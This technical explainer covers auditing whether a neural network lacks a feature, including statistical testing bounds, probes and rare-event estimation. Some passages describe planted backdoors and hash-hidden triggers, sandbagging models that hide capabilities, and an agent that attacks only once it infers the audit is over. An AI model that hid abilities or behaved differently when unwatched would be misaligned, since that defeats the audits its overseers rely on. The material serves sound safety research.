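# Auditing whether a neural network lacks an internal feature when an adversary may search for it

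## What it means for a network to lack a feature

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Auditing a network for absence means trying to show that the trained function does not contain some concept, mechanism or ability. For example, an auditor might try to show that an image classifier has no internal detector for a secret sticker, or that a language model cannot plan a cyberattack. The finding has to hold up even if an adversary with time to search later looks for what the auditor declared missing.

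AI safety arguments already rely on claims of this kind. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes the "inability argument" that a model could not carry out a dangerous action even if it had the motivation. This argument forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The evidence can come from tests of the action itself or from tests showing that the model lacks a skill the action needs, such as strategic planning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet, in general, rule out a given harmful capability. The difficulty is partly practical, but it also comes from the word "lack", which can mean several things.

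### Activations, features, circuits and capabilities

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums them and adds a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation. It then applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A unit "fires" when its activation is above zero. The activations of one layer are the input to the next. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses a small network as a running example. The network's first two units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the input (1, 2), the first unit has activation 3, and the second has pre-activation −1 and therefore activation 0.

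A layer's activations form a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A concept may correspond to a single unit, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also look for concepts along directions in this space. They choose a direction by picking one coefficient per unit, then multiply each activation by its coefficient and add the results. The sum, called a projection, measures how far the point lies along that direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists concepts that do not correspond to a single direction, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

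"Feature" has no settled meaning in this literature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) records the word being used for directions, entries in a learned dictionary of directions, and nodes in a circuit. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature influence the model's behaviour. A more modest definition works better for an audit: a feature is a property computed inside the network and measured by a stated function of its activations, such as the projection onto a given direction. Whether later layers use the property is then a separate question. Researchers have found a direction that steers whether a language model refuses requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that the same model may also represent refusal in other ways. An auditor who finds nothing along one direction has therefore learned only about that direction.

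A circuit is a set of units and connections in the network that carries out one identifiable computation. A standard example is a pair of attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) that together let a language model learn from its prompt.

A capability is a task the network can perform under a stated elicitation method. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observe that capability evaluation has grown quickly, but little work has examined what it means to have a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers one workable threshold. It treats a task as feasible when the probability of a correct answer exceeds a fixed margin, so that a finite amount of computing reliably produces a solution rather than an occasional lucky guess.

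Lacking a concept is also different from detecting that the concept is absent from an input. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons that activate more strongly when something is absent from an image. For example, a classifier can become more confident that an image shows an Irish setter because another breed's snout is absent. In the paper's basic construction, the neuron receives a negative weight from a snout detector, so the network does have the concept.

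### The twin units

Two small artificial units are enough to show most of what makes absence hard to audit. Their inputs are strings of 30 binary digits, x₁ to x₃₀. Fix a pattern s of the same length and write |s| for the number of ones in it. Both units compute

ReLU(sum of xᵢ where sᵢ = 1, minus sum of xᵢ where sᵢ = 0, minus b)

and they differ only in the constant b. The firing unit has b = |s| − 1 and the silent unit has b = |s|.

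When x = s, the first sum equals |s| and the second equals 0. Each digit where x differs from s lowers the pre-activation by 1, because it either removes a one from the first sum or adds a one to the second, which is subtracted. So if x differs from s in d digits, the pre-activation is |s| − d − b. For the firing unit, this is 1 − d, which is 1 when x = s and at most 0 otherwise, so ReLU outputs 1 on s and 0 on every other input. For the silent unit, it is −d, which is never positive, so the activation is 0 on every input, including s.

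With four digits and s = 1010, |s| is 2. The difference of sums is 2 for the input 1010, 1 for 1110 and −2 for 0101. Subtracting b = 1 and applying ReLU gives 1, 0 and 0, while using b = 2 gives 0 for all three inputs.

There are 2³⁰ strings of 30 digits, or 1,073,741,824. The twins give the same output on all of them except one.

### One witness against every case

A witness is an input, a probe or a fine-tuning run that shows that the feature is present. For the firing unit, the string s is a witness, and anyone can confirm it with a single evaluation. For the silent unit, no equally compact evidence can show that the feature is absent, because that claim covers a billion inputs.

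The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra likewise complained that testing software reveals bugs but never shows that none are left. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on his remark, notes that he knew of exceptions. If a function has finitely many inputs, trying them all is a proof. A laptop can do that for the twin units, but not for a function whose input is a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, because there are 2⁷⁸⁴ such pictures, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros.

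The asymmetry holds outside toy cases and appears wherever people test networks. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that attacking an image classifier can reveal inputs that fool it but cannot show that there are none, since a stronger attack may succeed later. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can give lower bounds on dangerous capabilities but not upper bounds. Barez and colleagues conclude that verifying the absence of a capability requires studying the network's internals.

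Looking inside the network helps, but it doesn't remove the asymmetry. The usual tool is a probe, a classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that if a probe gives different readings on two inputs, the network must represent them differently. If the readings are equal, the network may still represent the inputs differently, unless the probe discards no information from the representation. For example, the silent unit gives 0 for every string after ReLU, but before ReLU it gives 0 for s and a negative number for every other string. The network therefore has the information that the input is s, but reading the unit after ReLU discards it.

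### Three claims of absence

People who say that a network lacks something may be making any of these claims:

- The feature is never active on any allowed input.
- No probe in a stated class can read the concept from the activations better than a constant guess. (Guardedness is the technical name for this property, and for some classes of probe there are theorems that establish it.)
- Nobody can bring out the capability within a stated budget of prompting, steering or fine-tuning.

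None of them implies either of the others, and it takes three small networks to see why.

If the feature is the silent unit's activation, it is never active. Yet a probe that answers "yes" when the unit's pre-activation is above −0.5 recognises s without error, while a constant guess is right only half the time on a test set in which half the inputs are s. The network can also easily be made to pick out s, because anyone permitted to lower one bias by 1 can turn the silent unit into the firing one.

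Suppose we set to zero the weight that carries the firing unit's activation to the rest of the network, and no other path connects input to output. The unit still fires on s and a probe can still read it, but no prompt changes the output, so the capability is out of reach as long as the weights stay fixed. Something milder happens in real networks. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out that later layers can collapse a distinction that is clear in an intermediate layer, and Lee and colleagues accordingly separate forming a representation from using it.

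A concept can be unreadable by a linear probe without being absent in either of the other two senses. Suppose a layer holds two activations, a and b, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the concept is "exactly one of them is 1". A linear probe predicts with a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant. Neither activation correlates with the concept, so under squared error the best linear probe always guesses one half. But the function |a − b|, measured on the same layer, is active on half of all inputs, and the next layer can compute it as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). A network that does this performs the task perfectly on ordinary inputs.

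Such failures also occur outside constructed examples. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a probe with direct intervention on latents, the candidate features into which a sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations. For some latents, the probe indicated little or no effect, but removing them affected the output. In the largest group of these cases, 130 of 131 involved latents that never fired at the final position of the text, the only position the probe read.

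The wording of the concept matters as much as the position. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for telling black stones from white reached 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers instead probed for "my stone" against "your stone", accuracy at the fourth of seven layers rose to 99%. An auditor who tested only for colour might have reported that the model has no clean linear representation of the board.

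### The parts of an absence claim

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only for a given model, location, feature and distribution of inputs. They add a loss, which scores the probe's errors, and a tolerance ε. Write h(x) for the activations on input x and y(x) for the correct label. The feature is linearly present if there exist coefficients W and a constant c for which the probe Wh(x) + c has an average loss of at most ε against y(x). It is linearly absent if the average loss exceeds ε for every W and c. This is the same asymmetry between "there exists" and "for every" as before, but it applies to probes instead of inputs.

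An auditor who expects an adversary needs a longer list, because the adversary may choose inputs and alter weights.

| Part of the claim | What the auditor states | Entry for the silent unit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature function and threshold | The quantity measured, and the value above which it counts as active | Activation after ReLU, above 0 |
| Input set or distribution | Every input allowed, or the distribution that typical inputs follow | All 2³⁰ strings |
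| Class of probes | The readers that must fail, for instance all linear ones | None; the claim concerns activity only |
| Permitted weight changes | Edits, added noise or fine-tuning open to the adversary | None |
| Search budget | Queries, computing time or training steps open to the adversary | Unlimited |
| Error probability | The chance of a wrong certificate that the auditor accepts | 0 |

With these entries the claim is true, as the hand calculation above proves, but small changes to the list can change whether it holds. The claim is false if the adversary may shift the bias by 1. It is also false if the feature function is the pre-activation and the threshold is −0.5, with s as a counterexample. If the auditor replaces "all strings" with strings drawn uniformly at random and requires only that the feature be active less than once in a million draws, the claim also holds for the firing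 unit.

Capability claims tend to be vaguest about the search budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a testing configuration if it omits the means of elicitation (the prompting, tools or fine-tuning meant to bring the capability out). Naming the means is not enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks because it lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and the use of tools but offers no evidence that its own efforts match those of a likely attacker. Even undirected weight changes deserve the same care. In the experiments of *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), adding random noise to the weights sometimes raised the scores of models that were underperforming on purpose.

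### Soundness, completeness and two kinds of adversary

An audit procedure is sound if it never certifies a false absence claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. A randomized procedure can be sound only up to its error probability, and quantifying that probability requires statistical confidence bounds. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since an auditor who refuses every network is sound and one who approves every network is complete. Practical tools that prove properties of networks usually keep soundness and give up some completeness for speed. Lorenz and colleagues explain that the certificates these tools issue hold, but that the tools may fail to certify a network that deserves it.

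For the twins, an audit is sound if it refuses to certify the unit that fires, and complete if it certifies the one that stays silent. An auditor with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and see outputs, can tell the twins apart on only one input string. An auditor with white-box access, which includes the weights and activations, can tell them apart immediately by reading the value of b. Trained networks are rarely this simple, and for some of them computational hardness results rule out any efficient audit, even with access to the weights.

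The value of a certificate also depends on the adversary. Suppose the adversary starts searching only after the audit, with black-box access and no knowledge of s. Every wrong guess at s gets the same 0 from the firing unit, which gives no hint where to look next. If s is a random string, a million queries find it with a probability of about one in a thousand. An auditor could reasonably certify that such a search will probably fail.

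The same certificate gives no protection against an adversary who trained the network and chose s, because that adversary already knows s and needs only one query. Lorenz and colleagues distinguish attackers who control training and hand over a finished model from attackers who slip a few malicious samples into somebody else's training data. Either can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a secret trigger appears in the input, and the auditor's test data will not contain the trigger. Averages over test data offer little protection, since they hold only if later inputs follow the same distribution, and the attacker has every reason to choose inputs that don't. A sound proof over all allowed inputs protects against both kinds of adversary, for the network and the inputs it covers.

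The party that trained the network may have a reason to hide its abilities without intending sabotage. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* notes that developers may have an incentive to understate what a model can do if a high score would bring restrictions, and that a model with goals of its own might underperform for its own reasons. The paper calls this strategic underperformance sandbagging. An argument that a model lacks an ability because it scores poorly on tests assumes that the model is performing as well as it can, and an adversary of this kind would make that assumption false.

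## What random testing can and cannot show

The simplest audit runs the network on random inputs and records whether the feature fires. Even if it never fires, the network may still have the feature, firing too rarely to appear in the sample, so the auditor has to work out how often it could fire and still be missed.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the feature fires on an input drawn from the test distribution. One draw stays clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all stay clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor picks an error probability α, often 0.05, and rules out every p that would make a clean record less likely than α. The values that remain satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ α. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≥ ln α, and since ln(1 − p) is never more than −p,

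p ≤ −ln(α)/n.

At α = 0.05 the numerator is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts as 29 clean trials to bound the rate below 0.1, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001.

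The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty such audits would find nothing. It is not the probability that the rate is below 3/n, which also depends on what the auditor believed before the audit.

If a feature never activates in a million random tests, it could still activate at a rate of up to 3 in a million. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries. By the same calculation, a network used a billion times a day could have up to 3,000 activations a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take three billion clean tests. Low failure rates also matter in small deployments. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that an AI agent with a failure rate of 0.5% per action has a 99.3%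 chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions.

For the firing unit, p is 1/2³⁰, a little under one in a billion. A million random strings include s in only about one audit in 1,000, so both twins almost always get the same certificate. The certificate is correct, because the firing unit's rate is some 3,000 times lower than the limit, but it doesn't distinguish a unit that fires from one that never does. A 95% chance of drawing s takes about 3.2 billion random strings, three times the number that exist, because random draws repeat. Each extra digit doubles the number of draws needed, and for some networks, sampling inputs provably needs exponentially many tests.

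Test suites for language models are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers on the set, the bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, but a model that gives one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts would pass 59% of the time.

Even 520 may overstate n, because the derivation assumes independent tests but benchmark authors often write prompts as variations on a template. Kaur's approximate correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

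### Many features and flexible stopping

An auditor may want to check K features on the same n inputs. If none of them fires, 3/n still bounds the rate at which at least one of them fires, because that is a single event that never occurred. More often some features fire, and the auditor certifies only those that didn't, some of which may have stayed silent by chance. Out of a million features that each fire just over three times per million inputs, about 50,000 would stay silent through a million tests, and the 3/n bound would be wrong for all of them.

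The remedy is to allow each feature an error of α/K, because the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. The limit becomes

p ≤ ln(K/α)/n

for every silent feature at once, whether or not the features are related. With K = 1,000,000 and α = 0.05 the numerator is 16.8, so a million clean tests bound each silent feature at about 17 in a million instead of 3. That is a modest price for a million features. It rises steeply if every feature needs its own tests. Splitting a million tests among 100 features leaves 10,000 for each, and the limit is about 760 in a million.

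Auditors can stop testing whenever the record looks good enough, provided the feature has never fired. After n clean tests, they can claim that p, the probability that the feature fires on a given test, is at most 3/n. This claim is false only if the record stays clean past the point where 3/n drops below p, which has a probability of at most 5% whatever the stopping rule. That bound no longer holds if someone patches the network each time the feature fires and restarts the count from zero. If the patches do nothing and p is just above 3/n, each new run of n tests has about a 5% chance of staying clean, and the chance that at least one of 20 runs stays clean is 64%.

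*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid under this kind of testing. The bound is based on a hypothetical gambler who bets that the event's rate is below some threshold u. After each test, the gambler's capital is multiplied by 1 + λu if the event did not occur and by 1 + λ(u − 1) if it did, where λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the true rate is u or more, the game is fair or worse for the gambler, so the chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the capital after every test and stop once it reaches that level.

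For a single feature and u = 0.001, a gambler who bets everything (λ = 1) needs 2,998 clean tests, almost the same number as the fixed-size audit, but loses 99.9% of the capital if the feature activates once. A gambler who bets half (λ = 0.5) needs about 6,000 clean tests, but an activation only halves the capital, and about 1,400 more clean tests restore it. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting times.

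The method bounds the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, since developers can fix or plan for the known kinds. In a test on records of real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, certifying that this probability was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, which is a lot of testing for a weak claim.

### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian calculation can give a probability that the feature is absent, or that the next input will activate it, but it requires a prior, a distribution over p that expresses what the auditor believed before testing. If every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next input activates the feature after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2). After ten clean trials this is 1/12, or 8.3%, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes, while the 95% upper bound on p is about 26%.

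When random testing finds no activations, the upper limit on the activation rate depends heavily on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent was known to cause such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%. Even among priors meant to express ignorance, the choice of prior can put the limit anywhere between almost zero and 1.8%.

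Two reasonable priors can give very different predictions from the same test results. After n = 10⁶ random tests with no activation, the uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 1 + 10⁹), or about 0.1%, that the next billion random inputs also produce none. If the auditor instead knows that the unit is one of the twins and considers them equally likely, the probability is about 70%, because half of the prior is on a unit that can never fire.

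The second auditor has also learned almost nothing from the tests. A million clean results are 0.999 times as likely from the firing unit as from the silent one, so the probability that the unit fires drops only from 50% to 49.98%. Kaur proposes this likelihood ratio as the measure of how much evidence a clean result provides, and uses the severity of the possible mistakes to derive the ratio an auditor should require. If a wrong certificate is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, an auditor who starts from even odds should require a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio for the twins takes 4.9 billion random strings.

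Past cases can justify a prior for drug reactions, but they are a poor guide to how rare a trigger is when somebody may have planted it, because its rarity depends on how well the adversary wanted to hide it.

### Inputs that an adversary chooses

These figures all assume that inputs in use follow the test distribution, but an adversary who knows s can choose inputs that don't. If all billion daily uses are s, the firing unit is active a billion times a day, even though the certificate for 3 in a million is still correct for random strings.

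Kaur states the general point in one step. Let the feature fire only on some set of inputs A. If A is very rare in testing and very common in use, a clean test record puts no upper limit on the rate in use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, add that sampling gives no warning of how exposed the network is, because a sample of n inputs almost always shows zero activations whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. (Importance sampling, which draws likely triggers more often and corrects for it afterwards, can do better in some cases.)

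The limit can be corrected for some shifts. If no input is more than B times as likely in use as in testing, the rate in use is at most B times the rate in testing, so the limit becomes 3B/n. Li and colleagues extend their method to such shifts, provided that the tester knows the ratio for every input and that it stays below a fixed B. For the twins, an adversary who sends only s makes that string 2³⁰ times as likely as it was in testing. After a million clean tests, the corrected limit on the probability is about 3,200, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

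Test prompts can differ from ordinary use even without an adversary. Kaur compared two public suites of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison provides little evidence about an adversary's prompts, which may be much closer to the suites than ordinary queries are. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

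### Behaviour that changes after the audit

Repeated testing also assumes that what is being tested stays the same. Li and colleagues note that if the failure rate could change arbitrarily between tests, past tests would give no information about future ones. Their guarantee works because the probability of an unseen kind of failure can only fall as testing finds more kinds. An adversary can break the assumption that nothing changes by waiting until the audit ends to act, and a sandbagging model can break it without outside help.

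In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculates how much such an adversary gains. The auditor has black-box access to a robot or software agent, runs it through a series of episodes and records whether a harmful event occurs in each. Once the evidence rules out a high event rate, the auditor issues a permanent certificate and stops checking. The adversary can tamper with the system's inputs, for instance by altering what a tool returns. It sees when the certificate is issued and keeps its access afterwards.

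The adversary's best plan is simple. It does nothing until the certificate arrives and attacks in every episode after that. Until then the auditor's observations have exactly the distribution they would have without an adversary, so no test can detect the difference, however adaptive or randomised it is. Let v be the event rate under attack and c the rate without one, and suppose the auditor certifies unattacked systems with a probability of at least 1 − γ. Over H uninspected uses, the plan then causes at least

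H(v − c)(1 − γ)

extra events on average. With H = 1,000, v = 0.5, c = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, that is about 466. The length of the audit doesn't appear in the formula. A stricter test strengthens the claim about behaviour during the audit, but it lowers this number only if it also refuses certificates to more unattacked systems. Singh also proves that no other plan does better against one standard sequential test, assuming that attacks cost nothing and have no lasting effects.

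The firing unit is an extreme case. The adversary sends random strings until a million have produced no activation, then sends s every time. Since v is 1, c is almost 0 and the certificate is issued with a probability of 99.9%, the expected number of activations in 1,000 later uses is about 999.

Singh's experiments test the plan only in simulation. In one, the attacked robots broke a minimum-separation threshold in 34 of the 36 episodes after certification. The certificate had required only three clean episodes because it ruled out only event rates of 88% or higher, a setting Singh describes as diagnostic, not as a safety standard. A randomized comparison on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for software agents, gives better evidence. Singh continued each of 48 certified histories with four tasks under attack and four without it. The attacked runs violated a security goal in 96 of 192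 tasks, while the runs without the attack had no violations in the 191 tasks that finished.

The adversary may not need to see the certificate. In another experiment, a language model received only a noisy hint before each task, which read "review" 80% of the time during the audit and 20% afterwards. The model's average estimate of the probability that the audit was over was 0.07 during the audit and 0.74 after it. It committed 2.07 violations per run with these hints, compared with 1.41 when a fair coin determined the hints, but the difference is no longer clear if every task without a usable outcome is counted against it. Singh is the sole author of this preprint and has not released the episode records, but the main theorem has a short proof that doesn't depend on them.

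An auditor who keeps watching can still certify something. Singh analyses a monitor that compares the record during deployment with a reference rate p₀ and with many higher rates, and shuts the system down for good once the evidence for a higher rate is strong enough. If the unattacked rate never exceeds p₀, the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Against any adversary, including one that watches the monitor's running score, the number of events above p₀ per use is at most

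√(H(ln(H/α) + ε)/2) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀).

This bound grows roughly with the square root of H, while the excess without monitoring grows in proportion to H. For H = 100, p₀ = 0.225 and α = 0.05, the formula gives 21.6 events, and the best possible adversary achieves 13.7. In live runs of 24 tasks, the monitor cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8, partly because it stopped most runs early and the agents completed only about half of their tasks.

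The guarantee is more useful for frequent events than for rare features. With a reference rate of one in a million and a billion uses, the formula allows about 11 million activations above the reference, though the true worst case may be far lower. The auditor must also be able to trust the outcome records, and shutdown must be permanent. Because the monitor counts an activation only after it happens, it cannot prevent irreversible damage that a single activation can cause.

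## Estimating activations too rare to sample

A clean record of n random tests only limits a feature's rate to about 3/n. To put a figure on anything rarer, an auditor needs something other than counting. Wu and Hilton call this problem low probability estimation. Given a network M, a distribution over inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the network's output, the task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from the distribution,

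when that probability is far below 1/n and n is the number of times the auditor can afford to run the network. For an internal feature, C is the statement that the feature exceeds its threshold.

With a good estimator, the auditor also would not need to guess an adversary's exact input. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until the documents it reads convince it that the year is 2032. The auditor would struggle to forge newspapers from 2032 without knowing who is president, but could fill in the name and other unknown details at random, so that a tiny share of the documents happens to be convincing. Sampling from this distribution would almost never trigger the bad behaviour, but an accurate estimate of the behaviour's probability would still be above zero.

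### Importance sampling

Write p(x) for the probability of input x under the auditor's distribution. Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution, q, under which the event is more common, and multiplies each hit by p(x)/q(x) to correct for this:

Pr[event] = average, over x drawn from q, of (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[event occurs on x]

The last factor is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every input that triggers the event, but it is precise only if q produces such inputs often.

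The firing unit's trigger is a string s, which a uniformly random string matches with probability 2⁻³⁰. Suppose q makes each digit match s with probability 0.9. A draw from q is then s with probability 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%, and each hit has a weight of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. A thousand draws include s about 42 times, so the estimate is typically within 15% of the true rate. Uniform sampling would need almost 50 billion draws for the same precision.

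Building this q requires information about s, which gradients can provide. A gradient measures how much a small change in each part of the input would raise a score. Wu and Hilton worked with language models, which read text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and give every possible next token a score called a logit. The rare event they studied was a chosen target token having the highest logit.

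Their first method treats the positions in the text as independent. Let gᵢ(v) be the average amount by which token v at position i raises the target logit, according to the gradient. The method sets

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) · exp(gᵢ(v)/T)

where the temperature T controls how far q departs from p. Since gᵢ is an average over inputs drawn from q, and q depends on gᵢ, the method starts with q = p and updates both in batches.

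For the twins, the pre-activation can serve as the score. A digit that matches s raises it by 1 compared with one that doesn't, so T = 0.455 gives the matching probability of 0.9 used above. The activation after ReLU would not work, because it and its gradient are 0 on every string except s.

The silent unit has the same gradients, so the method draws s just as often, never records an activation and correctly returns 0. A thousand draws therefore distinguish the twins, which a million random tests could not do. But a result of 0 does not by itself give the auditor a useful upper limit. The 3B/n limit for a change of distribution is too large to help, because p(x)/q(x) can reach B = 5³⁰ here, or about 10²¹.

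Treating positions as independent misses combinations, such as a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Wu and Hilton's second method therefore scores the whole input by its target logit, M_t(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T)

This distribution is hard to sample from directly, so Wu and Hilton use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which takes a random walk through the inputs. Each step picks a position at random and uses the gradient to propose a new token for it. The algorithm then accepts or rejects the change with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to q(x). They discard the early part of the walk and average the weighted hits over the rest.

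### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation runs the network on ordinary samples, fits a distribution to the activations and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the event. It can therefore return a positive estimate without finding an input that triggers the event, whereas importance sampling must find at least one.

The simplest version fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit. Its estimates can be badly wrong, as the twins show. A random string differs from s in 15 digits on average, with a standard deviation of 2.74, so the mean pre-activation is −14 for the firing unit and −15 for the silent one. Gaussians with these means and that standard deviation exceed zero with probabilities of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. The first is about 170 times too high. The second should be 0, but it is 23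 times the firing unit's true rate.

An extrapolated estimate cannot serve as a certificate because, unlike the 3/n limit, it has no known chance of error. Its accuracy depends on an assumption about the tail of the distribution, and ordinary samples contain almost no information about the tail.

Wu and Hilton's better version, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution. It records the activations just before the logits on n inputs and rescales them so that different directions are uncorrelated. It then splits each sample into a component a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. If a and b are independent, combining a from one sample with b from another gives a synthetic sample as realistic as a real one. The n samples give n² synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. Sorting the values of a allows that share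 to be computed without checking every pair.

The same method works on the firing unit, because its pre-activation is the sum of one contribution from the first 15 digits and another from the last 15, and the two halves are independent in random strings. Among 2¹⁶ (65,536) random strings, about two match s in the first half and about two match it in the second. Pairing every first half with every second half gives an average of four full matches out of 2³² pairs, which is exactly 2⁻³⁰. The estimate is noisy and is 0 about a quarter of the time, but it can be above 0 even if s is not among the sampled strings. For the silent unit, the estimate is always 0.

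The saving depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the event. Wu and Hilton calculate that when they contribute equally, the method needs about p^(−1/2) samples to detect an event of probability p, or roughly 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If one part has twice the weight of the other, it needs p^(−5/9), or 100,000 for the same event. If one part alone determines the event, the method has no advantage over naive sampling.

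Drawing more samples does not correct the error caused by a false assumption of independence. If the two parts are never high at once in a network, the recombined samples can still indicate an event that no input produces. When Wu and Hilton ran the method with far more than its usual budget, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling, which they attribute to the independence assumption.

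### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, English words and fragments of Python code, with every token drawn independently. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and limited each method to roughly 2¹⁶ model calls, too few for naive sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

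If the true probability is p and the estimate is r, the loss is p/r − ln(p/r) − 1. The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
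| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents naive sampling, which would almost always return 0. Both kinds of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, and the random walk does best on the largest model, where Wu and Hilton suspect that interactions between tokens matter more. Losses vary widely around these averages. On the 4-layer model, the random walk's loss ranged from 0.55 on one distribution to 2.30 on another.

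These results probably overstate the accuracy of all the methods. Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which an auditor would not have. For the rarest tokens, the "true" probability was itself estimated from about four occurrences. More importantly for an absence audit, every target token was known to occur, so the experiment did not test what the methods estimate for an event that never happens.

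Quadratic logit decomposition does have the practical advantage that it can use the same samples for every target. Importance sampling needs new ones for each, which would take a lot of compute for an auditor with a million features to check.

### When nobody can find the trigger

Importance sampling fails if the triggering inputs exist but are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 binary digits. The function is quick to compute, but nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as 0. An easy way to estimate the probability is to treat all outputs as equally likely, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶.

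An adversary could hide a trigger by making a unit fire only when the SHA-256 hash of the input equals a stored string. An auditor who treats the hash outputs as random would estimate the same tiny probability of firing whether or not any allowed input produces that string. The estimate could be very close to the true rate and still not establish whether the feature is absent.

Hilton hopes that methods that analyse a network's internals will work better in less extreme cases. In the 2032 example, three neurons might each detect a different detail of the documents, and the bad behaviour might start only if all three fire. An algorithm that found this structure could detect the danger without producing a document that makes all three fire. For now, Hilton says, methods that search for inputs work better.

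### Estimates computed from the weights

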